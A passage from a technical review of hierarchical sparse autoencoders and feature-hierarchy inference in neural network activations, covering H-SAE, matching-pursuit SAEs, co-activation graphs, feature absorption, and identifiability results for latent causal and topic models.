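0.1 · ‖ED − diag(ED)‖_F / (m² − m),

where E and D are the top-level encoder and decoder, m is the number of top-level atoms, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It pushes each atom's encoder direction to be perpendicular to the other atoms' decoder directions. Its purpose was to discourage redundant features, but its clearest effect was to prevent dead atoms, which stayed well under 1%. Because it compares only top-level atoms, it does not set the angle between a parent and its child. The top-level error does that.

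The narrow subspaces also limit how different the children can be from each other. Among 16 directions in four dimensions, at least two must have an absolute cosine similarity of 0.45 or more, and for 64 directions in eight dimensions the minimum is 0.33. The design follows Park and colleagues' theory that sibling concepts form a simplex, but a simplex with 16 corners needs 15 dimensions. Some of the similarity between sibling atoms in an H-SAE therefore comes from the architecture.

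The H-SAE was trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, computed on Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed them better than a flat TopK SAE with as many atoms as the H-SAE had at its top level. The version with 64 children per parent matched a flat SAE that needed four times as much computation. Part of the gain may come from using more atoms per input, since an H-SAE can use 32 parents and 32 children while the flat SAE could use only 32 atoms.

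The H-SAE was also somewhat better at using the same atoms across languages. On average, an English sentence and its French translation shared 3.8 of their eight strongest atoms on the last token, compared with 3.1 for the flat SAE.

The published examples are readable, but in many of them the children are not subcategories of the parent. A "marriage" atom has children for "divorce" and "engagement", and an "airport" atom has a child for the word "airport" itself. These children narrow down a topic, but a divorce, for example, is not a kind of marriage. Grandien and colleagues trained H-SAEs on images and found that children were generally no more specific than their parents.

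### MP-SAE: one atom at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, leave the links out and change how the encoder selects atoms. Their MP-SAE uses *matching pursuit*, an older method from signal processing:

1. Start with the whole input as the remainder r.
2. Find the atom d with the largest inner product d·r.
3. Add d·r to that atom's coefficient and subtract (d·r)d from r.
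4. Repeat for a set number of steps or until r is small.

Costa and colleagues want dictionaries with *conditional orthogonality*, meaning that atoms on different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular while atoms on the same level may overlap. This can hold exactly only if the first level's atoms do not span the whole space. Matching pursuit does not guarantee it, because although the remainder after each step is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, a later step can bring back a component along an earlier atom. In practice, they found the remainder nearly perpendicular to all the chosen atoms.

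The comma example shows which directions the method favours. Let one atom be p and let the other, scaled to length one, be one of the following. The table gives the squared error on a comma:

| Comma atom | Parent strength 1, one step | Parent strength 1, two steps | Parent strength 2, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c + 0.5p | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| c + p | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

With two steps of matching pursuit and a parent whose strength varies, only the perpendicular atom c gives a perfect reconstruction. The merged atom does just as well if the strengths are fixed, and better if there are too few steps. Matching pursuit therefore discourages partial absorption but can still lead to full absorption.

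The perpendicular direction is again a convention. If the network's comma direction were c + 0.5p, two steps with p and c would still reproduce every comma exactly, but two steps with the true atoms would not.

Costa and colleagues tested MP-SAE on artificial data that suited it well. The data had 20 features: 11 were top-level, and three of these had three children each. Parents and children were perpendicular, and feature strengths varied around 1.5. When siblings were uncorrelated or had a correlation of 0.3, MP-SAE recovered the dictionary, while ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. Matryoshka SAEs avoided absorption in some runs but gave siblings negative correlations, as expected if parents drift towards the family mean. At a sibling correlation of 0.6, MP-SAE recovered only part of the structure within levels, and at 0.9 it kept the levels apart but recovered the siblings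 less well.

With the same number of active atoms, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs on four vision models. Its dictionaries contained more overlapping atoms overall, but the atoms it used together overlapped less. MP-SAE can also run extra steps after training without increasing the error, whereas a TopK SAE can get worse when k changes.

In later comparisons, MP-SAE's good reconstruction did not come with good features. *Tree SAE* reports more feature absorption in MP-SAE than in a flat TopK SAE. *SynthSAEBench* found that MP-SAE reconstructed artificial data best but recovered the true features poorly.

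The order in which MP-SAE selects atoms does not provide the parent–child links. MP-SAE selects the atom with the largest inner product at each step, so a child with strength 3 comes before a parent with strength 1.

### Dead children and misplaced links

A gated child is trained only on inputs where its parent fires, so the child of a rare or inactive parent may never learn anything. In a four-layer Tree SAE without reallocation, 8% of the third layer's atoms were dead at the end of training. With reallocation, the rate was almost zero in every layer after about 40,000 steps. The paper still lists a high number of dead atoms among its limitations, probably because the reallocation test applied the loss for dead atoms to all layers, while the main experiments applied it only to the first. Halfway through training, the remaining dead atoms move to the root, where they have no parent and can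 fire on any input.

A gate also passes a parent's mistakes to its descendants. If each atom on a path of four independently misses 5% of its inputs, the last one can fire on at most 81% of the inputs where it should.

Some features have no suitable parent. The mismatch rose from 21.3 to 24.0 when Luo and colleagues forced every HSAE atom below the top level to have a parent, and to 22.8 when they instead limited each parent to two children. The H-SAE lacks this flexibility and gives every parent 16 or 64 children, however many natural subdivisions its concept has.

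Early links can also persist by accident. HSAE can revise all of its links, but a Tree SAE moves only dead children, and an H-SAE moves none. Suppose an atom that would otherwise learn to represent commas starts out under "French". It can fire only on French text, so it may learn to represent French commas instead. That is useful enough to keep the atom alive, so it stays under "French". The dictionary then needs separate atoms for commas in other languages, much like the repeated "doctor" atoms in a forced tree.

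Measuring co-activation cannot detect a child linked to the wrong parent, because a hard gate makes the parent active on every input where the child is active.

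## Finding the hierarchy afterwards in a flat dictionary

If nothing in the encoder forces two atoms to fire together, their co-activation is evidence about the data. One can therefore train an ordinary dictionary, with no links between atoms, and then look for parents and children by comparing the inputs on which each atom fires. This approach can show that there is no tree, which is impossible when the tree is built in. But any damage that flat training does to the parent atoms also affects the resulting graph.

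### From firing counts to links

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Count how often each pair of atoms fires together.
2. Link A to B as its parent if A fires on nearly all of B's inputs.
3. Remove each link that a longer path already implies.
4. Read the inputs on which linked atoms fire, to see whether the link makes sense.

Suppose a dictionary has atoms for punctuation marks, for commas and for commas inside numbers, plus a dense atom with no clear meaning. On 100,000 tokens they fire 10,000, 6,000, 600 and 92,000 times. The table gives the share of the column atom's inputs on which the row atom also fires:

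| Candidate parent | Punctuation | Comma | Comma in number | Dense atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Comma | 0.59 | – | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Comma in number | 0.06 | 0.10 | – | 0.01 |
| Dense atom | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | – |

A threshold of 0.9 gives six links. Three of them are redundant, such as the one from "punctuation" to "comma in number", which follows from the path through "comma". The other three form a chain from the dense atom through "punctuation" and "comma" to "comma in number". The first link in this chain is an accident, because the dense atom fires on 92% of all tokens.

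Published recipes differ mainly in how they handle such accidents. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) weight each input by the child's coefficient, so that the child's faint activations count for less. Grandien and colleagues adopt this weighting with a threshold of 0.9. They also ignore atoms that fire on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, and remove any atom whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary. This last rule would usually remove a dense atom.

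Peng and colleagues require a parent to fire at least five times as often on the child's inputs as it does overall. In the example, this ratio is 9.8 for "punctuation" and "comma" but only 1.01 for the dense atom and "comma". They also require a child to cover at most half of its parent's inputs, which excludes near-copies. That rule would wrongly remove the link between "punctuation" and "comma", because 59% of the punctuation marks are commas, and would leave "comma in number" with two unlinked parents.

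### Masked cosine similarity

The main alternative compares the atoms' coefficients instead of counting how often they fire. Bricken and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between two atoms' coefficients twice, once on the tokens where the first atom fires and once on the tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value. Bussmann and colleagues used only the child's tokens, which gives the link a direction. They multiplied the similarity by the ratio of the child's largest coefficient to the parent's, and accepted a link if the score exceeded 0.6.

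If every coefficient is 0 or 1, the similarity before this scaling is the square root of the share in the table, so a parent that fires on only 36% of its child's inputs meets a threshold of 0.6. If the coefficients vary, the similarity also depends on their pattern. For example, if a child has coefficients 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs and its parent has 3, 2 and 1, the similarity is 0.71, although both atoms fire on all three inputs.

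*Tree SAE* compares four versions of the measure and finds that the best treats coefficients as on or off and omits the scaling, while the worst uses actual coefficients with the scaling. This is possibly because the scaling lowers the score of a faint child but raises that of a parent that never fires strongly.

### Links that absorption hides

If absorption leaves the punctuation atom firing on only 120 of the 6,000 commas, the share in the table falls from 0.98 to 0.02, and the link disappears.

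Zhang and colleagues list tokens of this kind from a TopK SAE with about 4,000 atoms. On "stal", "stens" and "stereotyp", an atom that had absorbed the letter S had coefficients above 20, while the main S atom's coefficient was zero. They also mapped 1,628 human concepts, including letters and other spelling features, into the lattice of the SAE's firing sets. In 96% of the pairs where one concept contains another, the larger concept had no place of its own in the lattice, because no atom fired on all of its tokens. Exact containment is therefore too strict a test for finding hierarchy in real dictionaries.

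A lower threshold recovers some lost links but also admits more accidental ones. Comparing the atoms' directions can help, since a merged atom p + c has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with p. But in the first-letter experiments, the atom for "short" had a similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction it had absorbed, so a search by direction could easily miss it.

### Links that should not be there

*Tree SAE* gives two examples of false links. In one, an atom fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Co-activation suggested three children for it. Two were special cases of time words, but the third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time atom was also faintly active on those political words, and the usual count treats any nonzero coefficient as active. Weighting by the child's coefficient would not help, because the parent is the faintly active one.

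The other false parent pointed roughly along the first principal component of the activations. It fired on 20% of the test tokens and had no discernible meaning, yet for most of the rarer, interpretable atoms, it was active whenever they were. By chance, it would be active only about 20% of the time that one of those atoms was. The dictionary was a Tree SAE, so its gates may have caused part of this overlap. The ratio test of Peng and colleagues would only just accept such links, because 1/0.2 is exactly 5, the test's threshold.

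To exclude these cases, the paper adds a *reconstruction condition*. It treats the direction d* of a linear probe for the child's firing set as the true direction of the child's concept. The score is

min(d* · a_c, d* · a_p),

so both atoms must point towards the concept. The political atom's link to the time atom scored low, as did the links from the principal-component atom to the ten children with the highest overlap.

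This condition is not enough without co-activation. For an atom that represents "Monday", the probe was closer to an atom for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" than to the time atom, so a search by direction alone would have led to the wrong parent.

The score also depends on the probe's training method. Suppose commas are p + c, other punctuation marks are p and all other tokens are zero. If 60 of 1,000 tokens are commas and 40 are other marks, the difference between the average comma and the average of everything else has a cosine similarity of 0.69 with p. But the classifier with the widest margin uses only c, because p does not distinguish commas from other marks, so it would give the true parent a score of zero. The time atom was among the atoms closest to its real children's probes, so the probes in these experiments must have kept part of the parent's direction.

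A child with several parents needs a joint test, and *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) provides one with three requirements. The set of candidate parents must be active on enough of the child's inputs, their combined contribution must resemble the child's, and adding the child must reduce the reconstruction error. The second requirement suits dictionaries in which the child's atom repeats its parents' directions, but it would work poorly for a refinement perpendicular to its parents.

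A link can pass such tests even if the child is not a kind of the parent. Wittenmayer and colleagues count co-activation within small image patches, because counting across whole images could make "cow" a child of "field". Their links still include parts, such as a turtle's shell under "turtle". *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) counts a containment link as taxonomic if the two atoms share at least half of their eight top tokens. By this criterion, 99.6% of 916 links are not taxonomic. This probably overstates the problem, since the top eight tokens of an atom for female names might not include "Lily" even if "Lily" is a true child.

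### Parents that return in larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues' theorems predict that a large enough flat dictionary, with a suitable number of active atoms, learns parent features as well as child features. To test this, they trained TopK SAEs on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one vector. They used about 90 million texts and nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 atoms. The number of active atoms per text rose from 32 in the four smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest.

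They called an atom persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. In the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 72.6% of atoms persisted for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. This is high, considering that two Gemini dictionaries of that size with different random seeds matched on 87% of their atoms. More common atoms were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. At 32,768 atoms, only 48.5% of the Gemini atoms persisted.

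A threshold of 0.7 is loose for studying parents, because the merged atom p + c would count as a match for p. Peng and colleagues also matched atoms by the correlation between their coefficients, which gave 59.7% and 66.4%. For rare features that are either on or off, the correlation between a parent and its child is roughly the square root of the fraction of the parent's inputs that the child covers, so a threshold of 0.7 separates a parent from a merged child only if the child covers less than about half of those inputs.

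More direct evidence comes from three hierarchies with known labels: word prefixes, places and biological species. For each category, Peng and colleagues chose the atom and threshold with the best F1 score on one part of the data, then tested them on another. At every level of each hierarchy, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms.

Some parents disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned. The table shows how often the best Gemini atom for words starting with "a" fired on words with four longer prefixes:

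| Atoms in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the dictionary with 2,048 atoms, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own atoms, and each included part of the "a" direction. A search for links in that dictionary would probably not connect "a" to any of the three. In the largest dictionaries, the median cosine similarity between atoms for "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 with 32,768 atoms to 0.008 with 131,072, which suggests that the children no longer shared the parent's direction.

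The disappearance and return did not occur when Peng and colleagues also allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 active atoms. The limit on active atoms, rather than the size of the dictionary, was therefore probably the main cause of the splitting. This may also explain why SAEBench found more absorption in larger dictionaries. A larger dictionary has more room for merged atoms, and if the limit on active atoms stays the same, merging still uses fewer coefficients.

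Raising the number of active atoms from 32 to 128 also lowered the share of persistent directions in the 4,096-atom dictionaries, to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron. All these results concern embeddings of whole texts, and Peng and colleagues suggest a language model's internal activations as a natural next test.

They then searched the largest Gemini dictionary for links. Besides meeting the earlier requirements, the child and parent had to activate together at least 100 times. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the overlap also had to be at least 0.70, which makes the test stricter for rare children. For example, an overlap of 90 out of 100 has a lower end of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for 900 out of 1,000. They found 154,316 links and kept 114,762 after removing shortcuts.

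The published examples include paths from "food" through "potatoes" to "hash browns", and from "music" through "jazz" to "John Coltrane". The food hierarchy also contains an atom for a stock sentence about calories, which is related to food but is not a kind of food. Peng and colleagues chose these branches because they were interpretable, so the examples do not show how many of the 114,762 links are equally sensible.

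### Six kinds of SAE on images

Grandien and colleagues reach a less optimistic conclusion. They define seven requirements for a concept hierarchy and a way to measure each without labels:

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each atom has a clear meaning | Similarity among the images that activate it |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Its images resemble each other more than the parent's do |
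| Siblings are related | Similarity between their average images |
| An active child implies an active parent | Share of the child's inputs on which the parent fires |
| The parent is usually at least as strong | Share of joint inputs on which its coefficient is at least the child's |
| A parent often appears with a child | Share of the parent's inputs on which any child fires |
| Their strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

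On the ImageNet hierarchy of object categories, which people built, the second measure agreed with 94% of the links.

They applied these measures to six types of SAE with about 6,144 atoms each, trained on representations from three image encoders. The H-SAE comes with a fixed tree. For the others, they built a graph from co-activation. These are the results for CLIP:

| SAE | Atoms in the graph | Grandchildren or deeper |
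|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 |

The flat SAE did surprisingly well. About a third of its atoms entered the graph, and its children were mostly more specific than their parents. But its parents rarely appeared with their children. The graphs are shallower than the paths Peng and colleagues found, perhaps because the dictionaries are much smaller and the overlap threshold is stricter.

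Only nested sparsity produced many deeper levels. One of its branches went from birds to chickens and then to roosters, hens and eggs. Another put swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool", presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for both. Some of the depth may come from near-copies of atoms, which easily pass a co-activation threshold. About 1,700 atoms fired together with a sibling on more than half of the inputs where either one fired. It was also less clear at the lower levels that children were more specific than their parents.

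The empty graph for MP-SAE is probably due to its encoder, which selects each new atom using only what the previous atoms left unexplained. Masked cosine similarity did produce a graph for MP-SAE, but only 3% of the children were more specific than their parents, and the parents fired on only 12% of their children's inputs. Both percentages would be low if many links pointed the wrong way.

### Soft absorption

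Every type of SAE with a graph had many families in which the parent weakened as its children grew stronger, although the average correlation between parent and child strengths was positive.

The parent–child exchange, which changes the parent's coefficient to z_p + t z_c, can produce this pattern by itself. If the original strengths are independent, the parent's new coefficient tends to fall as the child's rises when t is negative, and to rise with it when t is positive. Flat sparsity penalties favour negative values of t, so we would expect them to produce soft absorption.

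This also means that choosing a large positive t can satisfy two of the seven requirements. The parent's and child's strengths then rise together, and the parent's eventually becomes larger, even after the child's atom is rescaled to length one. Meeting these requirements makes a dictionary easier to use, but it does not show that the child's atom matches the direction the network itself uses.

### Imposing a tree or inferring one

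The H-SAE shows that guaranteed co-activation is weak evidence of a hierarchy in meaning. Its parents and children fired together consistently, but almost none of the children were more specific than their parents. For example, one parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but the images that most activated one of its children had no visible theme. Grandien and colleagues attribute this mainly to the poor quality of the child atoms. Their H-SAE had only 361 parents and worked on images, so the result may not apply to the larger H-SAE for language, whose published examples were easier to read.

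Links in an inferred graph are more informative than links in a fixed tree because the inferred graph could have had none. But an empty graph does not prove that the network has no hierarchy. The flat SAE yielded 2,120 linked atoms on the same CLIP representations for which MP-SAE yielded none. The inferred graph also depends on training choices. For example, a limit of 32 active atoms hid the "a" prefix feature that a limit of 128 preserved.

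Which method is better depends partly on the purpose. Switching off a concept together with all its special cases requires parents and children that fire together reliably, which an imposed tree guarantees. For exploring which concepts a model has, sensible links matter more, and an inferred graph is safer because it can leave an atom without a parent.

Peng and colleagues expect larger flat dictionaries to reduce the need for a built-in hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with fixed upper levels and lower levels inferred from the data. They also suggest accepting less sparse codes in exchange for a more consistent hierarchy. The method in *When Trees Are Not Enough* combines them differently, by inferring the graph from the current dictionary during training. A wrong early link can disappear later, but the atoms may have started to adapt to it by then.

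## When hierarchical causal models and topic models are provably recoverable

A hierarchy inferred from a trained dictionary can look sensible and still be wrong, because no theorem connects the inferred graph to the process that produced the data. Such theorems exist for causal models and topic models, but most require some measurements that depend on only one hidden variable. The coordinates of an activation vector do not provide these measurements.

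### Hidden causes of hidden causes

In a *latent hierarchical causal model*, hidden variables cause other hidden variables, and the lowest ones cause the measurements. In a questionnaire, for example, a general trait may influence narrower traits, which influence the answers to individual questions. "Parent" here means a direct cause. The effects of a causal parent can still vary when its value is low, whereas a comma feature cannot be active unless its parent is. A *pure child* is a variable with a single direct cause.

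The simplest models are linear, so each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Linear Non-Gaussian Latent Hierarchical Structure*, prove that the measurements of such a model determine its whole graph, including the direction of every arrow. The proof requires the noise to be non-Gaussian and every hidden variable to have at least three neighbours, including at least two pure children. It also assumes *faithfulness*, which means variables are never independent by coincidence.

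*Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (2022) allows Gaussian noise but recovers less. For a group of k hidden variables that act together, it requires at least k + 1 pure children and k + 1 other neighbours, among other restrictions. The covariances then determine the graph up to *Markov equivalence*, so the directions of some arrows remain undetermined. Certain redundant hidden variables also cannot be detected from the covariances, so the method merges them with their parents.

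### A rank test by hand

Suppose two hidden variables L and M each have variance 1, their covariance is 0.5, and the four measurements are

X₁ = L + e₁, X₂ = 2L + e₂, X₃ = M + e₃, X₄ = 3M + e₄.

The noise terms e are independent, so they do not affect the covariance between two different measurements. The covariances between the first two measurements and the last two are:

| | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|
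| X₁ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| X₂ | 1 | 3 |

The second row is twice the first, so the matrix has rank 1. Under the theorem's conditions, the rank equals the smallest number of hidden variables that block every path between the two groups. Here L alone is enough. Pairing the measurements differently gives another result:

| | X₂ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 | 1.5 |
| X₃ | 1 | 3 |

These rows are not proportional, so the rank is 2 and a single hidden variable cannot block all the paths. If all four measurements had one common cause, the second matrix would also have rank 1. Together, the two tests place X₁ and X₂ under one hidden variable and X₃ and X₄ under another.

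The covariances are the same whether L causes M, M causes L or a third variable causes both, but non-Gaussian noise can distinguish these cases. In all three cases, X₁ − 2X₃ is uncorrelated with X₂. If L causes M, then M = 0.5L + h, where h is M's own noise, so L cancels out of X₁ − 2X₃, which is then fully independent of X₂. If M causes L, X₁ − 2X₃ and X₂ both contain M and the noise specific to L, so they are dependent unless everything is Gaussian.

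Xie and colleagues build their algorithm from tests of this kind, which look for an uncorrelated combination and then check whether it is also independent. In *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables* (2023), Xie, Huang and colleagues extend the method from single hidden variables to groups of them. *Some General Identification Results for Linear Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure* (2023) relaxes the non-Gaussian assumption and some restrictions on the graph.

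With finite data, an estimated matrix almost never has exactly reduced rank, so the rank method relies on a statistical test. In simulations with several paths between variables and Gaussian noise, the method found 70% of the groups of measurements from 2,000 samples and 86% from 10,000. On trees, 5,000 samples were enough to find every group.

### Nonlinear and discrete hierarchies

*Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of linearity. Its method learns what information each measurement shares with all the others. Under the paper's conditions, this information is equivalent to the measurement's direct causes. The method then treats the recovered variables as measurements and repeats the process up the hierarchy.

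It recovers the whole graph, with directions, and each hidden variable up to an invertible function. It might return the cube of a hidden variable, for example, but not a mixture of two hidden variables. The main conditions are:

- Every hidden variable has at least two pure children.
- No directed path connects two variables that share a cause.
- The measurements contain enough information to compute every hidden variable and every noise term.
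- The effects of the hidden variables vary enough over their range.

In simulations of a single step, the recovered variables explained 83% to 93% of the variance in the true variables. An earlier approach, which assumes that each of two sets of measurements contains all the shared information, explained 67%. On a personality test with about 19,500 responses per question, the method grouped questions by the trait they were meant to measure, but left some out.

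Such a guarantee would rule out the parent–child exchange, because the parent's new coefficient, z_p + t z_c, mixes two hidden variables. Sparse dictionaries allow the exchange, so they must violate at least one of the conditions. They most obviously violate the condition on pure children, since each coordinate of an activation vector usually depends on many features.

In *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) study hidden variables that take a finite number of values, such as a dog's breed or the shape of its ears. These variables and continuous factors such as lighting together generate an image. The images determine each lowest-level variable up to renaming its values, and the hierarchy above these variables up to Markov equivalence, after merging redundant variables.

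The rank test for this case uses tables of joint probabilities for two groups of variables. It finds the smallest number p such that a table is the product of a nonnegative matrix with p columns and one with p rows. This number equals the number of joint values of the smallest set of variables that separates the two groups. On nine simulated graphs, the method reached F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.98, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for a baseline without higher-level hidden variables.

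The theorem requires every combination of values to have positive probability. A strict hierarchy of features violates this, because "comma" is never on while "punctuation mark" is off. One could merge the two into a single variable with the values "none", "comma" and "other mark". The theorem could then recover these three values up to renaming, but not the fact that two of them are kinds of punctuation. Adding a higher-level variable for punctuation would bring back the impossible combination.

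### Recovering only what is shared

Many methods for finding hidden structure require strong assumptions about the graph or the distribution (*Differentiable Causal Discovery for Latent Hierarchical Causal Models*, 2024). In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study how much the data still determine under weaker assumptions. They assume that a smooth function maps the hidden variables Z to the measurements X without losing information. Their results concern which hidden variables affect which measurements.

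Suppose hidden variables Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ affect one measurement, while Z₃ and Z₄ affect another. By the theorem, any model that fits the data with no more links between hidden variables and measurements than the true model may mix Z₁ with Z₂, which both affect only the first measurement. But it separates that pair from Z₃ and Z₄, and Z₃ from Z₄. The data also determine the pattern of links, up to relabelling the hidden variables.

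If the measurements differ enough in which hidden variables affect them, each hidden variable ends up in its own block, and the data determine all of them up to a separate distortion of each. The links need not be sparse, since almost every hidden variable can affect almost every measurement as long as the patterns differ. But in the simulations, recovery was poor when every hidden variable affected every measurement.

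An SAE violates two further assumptions of the theorem. The effect of the hidden variables on a measurement must change from input to input, but a linear decoder has constant effects. Every possible set of hidden values must also have positive density, but an SAE's coefficients are never negative and are exactly zero on most inputs.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a penalty on links is more useful than the usual penalty on active hidden variables. They compared the two in three kinds of image generator, on three datasets with known factors such as shape and colour. The penalty on links usually separated the factors better. In one case, it raised a standard score from 0.48 to 0.58, while the penalty on activity left it at 0.48. They connect this result to absorption in SAEs, but they did not test any SAEs. In an SAE, the corresponding penalty would favour atoms with few nonzero entries, which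 makes sense only if the individual coordinates of an activation have a meaning.

### Topic trees in which the prior supplies the hierarchy

A *topic model* describes each document as a mixture of topics, where each topic is a probability distribution over words. Blei, Griffiths and Jordan arrange the topics in a tree using a prior they call the *nested Chinese restaurant process*. The prior assigns each document one path down from the root. At every node, the path continues along an existing branch with probability proportional to the number of earlier documents assigned to that branch, or along a new branch with probability proportional to a constant γ. Each word in the document comes from one of the topics on its path.

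Suppose ten documents have passed through a node, with six taking the first branch, three the second and one the third. With γ = 1, the next document takes these branches with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 1/11, and opens a new one with probability 1/11.

Every document passes through the root, so common words tend to collect there, as they do in topic trees learned with the tree norm. But the prior strongly influences the shape of the tree. For 1,000 documents, the expected number of branches at the root under the prior alone is 1.7 for γ = 0.1, 7.5 for γ = 1 and 27 for γ = 5.

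The number of branches depends on the text, but the model assumes that each document follows one path whatever the text contains. If the documents describe people by nationality and profession, the model still fits these crossing attributes into a tree, so finding a tree with this model is not evidence that the documents have a tree structure.

### Anchor words

A topic model expresses expected word frequencies as a matrix product AW. The matrix A contains the topics, with one row per word and one column per topic, and W contains the topic weights, with one row per topic and one column per document. Many pairs of nonnegative matrices can have the same product, so recovering the topics requires further assumptions.

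Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models*, assume that every topic has an *anchor word*, a word with probability at least p in that topic and zero in all others. "Soccer" might be an anchor word for a topic about sports. *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023) traces this condition, called *separability*, to Donoho and Stodden's 2003 work on nonnegative matrix factorization.

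Anchor words help because only one topic can produce each of them. The frequency of "soccer" across documents is proportional to the weight of the sports topic, so the row for "soccer" in AW is a scaled copy of a row of W. With one anchor word for each topic, we can recover W up to scale and then solve for A. We do not need to know the anchor words in advance, because if we rescale every word's row to sum to one, the anchor words' rows are corners and all the other rows are weighted averages of them.

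Real documents are too short to give good estimates of their expected word frequencies. Arora and colleagues instead use how often pairs of words occur together across many documents. They prove that their algorithm recovers the topics to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, even from short documents. The number of documents in their bound grows only logarithmically with vocabulary size, but its main term grows with the sixth power of 1/p, so halving p multiplies that term by 64.

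Recovering the topics does not always reveal how they are related. In the *Pachinko allocation model*, a DAG above the topics determines which of them tend to occur together. Arora and colleagues can recover the topics in this model, but they note that two different sets of parameters for the graph can produce the same topic mixtures, so they can't be told apart however much text is available.

### A parent topic without an anchor

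Suppose the vocabulary is "team", "goal" and "serve", and the true topics are:

| Topic | "team" | "goal" | "serve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Football | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tennis | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

"Goal" is an anchor for football and "serve" is one for tennis. Sport has no anchor, because its only word also appears in both of its child topics.

A document that is half about sport in general and half about football has word frequencies of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If we replace football with a topic that contains only "goal", the same document is 75% sport and 25% the new topic. Similar changes to the weights work for every other document, and we can remove "team" from the tennis topic in the same way. This is the parent–child exchange with t = 0.5, followed by rescaling the child's topic so that its probabilities sum to one.

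In the stripped model, each topic has a word that no other topic uses. The anchor-word algorithm would therefore return this incorrect model, and more documents would only make its estimate of that model more precise.

Several papers weaken the condition, including *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (2016). But no condition on the topics alone can make A and W unique in this example, because whenever a child uses all of its parent's words, one can subtract a little of the parent from the child without making any probability negative. *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (2025) instead imposes anchor words as a constraint, without assuming that the true topics have them. In the example, "football" would then mean the stripped topic by convention.

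Earlier proofs assumed that each document has only one topic. Arora and colleagues point out that this is a strong form of separability for W instead of A. A milder version requires only that each topic have some documents to itself. Suppose every document about football is at least half about sport in general. The purest football document then has frequencies 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and a method that relies on pure documents would mistake these for the football topic:

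| Assumption | Recovered football topic ("team", "goal", "serve") |
|---|---|
| Each topic has a word to itself | 0, 1, 0 |
| None (true topic) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Each topic has a document to itself | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |

The first assumption wrongly removes words that the football topic shares with its parent, while the second wrongly adds part of the parent topic to it.

### Conditions that could hold for activations

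An SAE can be read as a topic model, as the title of *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) suggests. Activation vectors correspond to documents, coordinates to words and atoms to topics. An anchor would then be a coordinate in which only one atom has a nonzero entry. Learned atoms generally have nonzero entries in almost every coordinate, so anchors are unlikely to exist. A dictionary also usually has more atoms than the activation vector has coordinates, in which case not every atom can have an anchor. The pure-children condition is even harder to meet, because each hidden variable needs at least two pure children.

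The other conditions on links fail for the same reason. If all features affect all coordinates, no feature has a distinctive set of effects, and Zheng and colleagues' blocks merge into one. The rank test does not help either. With thousands of features, the covariance matrix between two groups of coordinates will usually have full rank, so we can infer only that many hidden variables connect the groups.

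Sparse links are more plausible for genes. Moran and Krishnan (2026), in *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis*, model gene expression in patients with different diseases, using some factors shared by all the diseases and others specific to one. They describe a known problem with linear models of this kind, in which all the signal can move from the shared factors into the specific ones without changing the fit. This resembles feature splitting, with the shared factors as parents. In their own model, each gene depends on only a few factors, and they prove that the data then determine each factor up to a transformation of that factor alone.

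The rank test can mislead when the measurements are the coefficients of a trained SAE and sibling features are treated as pure children of a hidden parent, because siblings that exclude one another violate the assumption of independent noise. Suppose four features are each either on or off, no two are ever on together, and their firing rates are f₁ to f₄. The covariance between features i and j is −fᵢfⱼ, so the 2×2 covariance matrix between any two of them and the other two has rank 1. The test would therefore suggest a common cause for any four such features, whether or not they have a parent.

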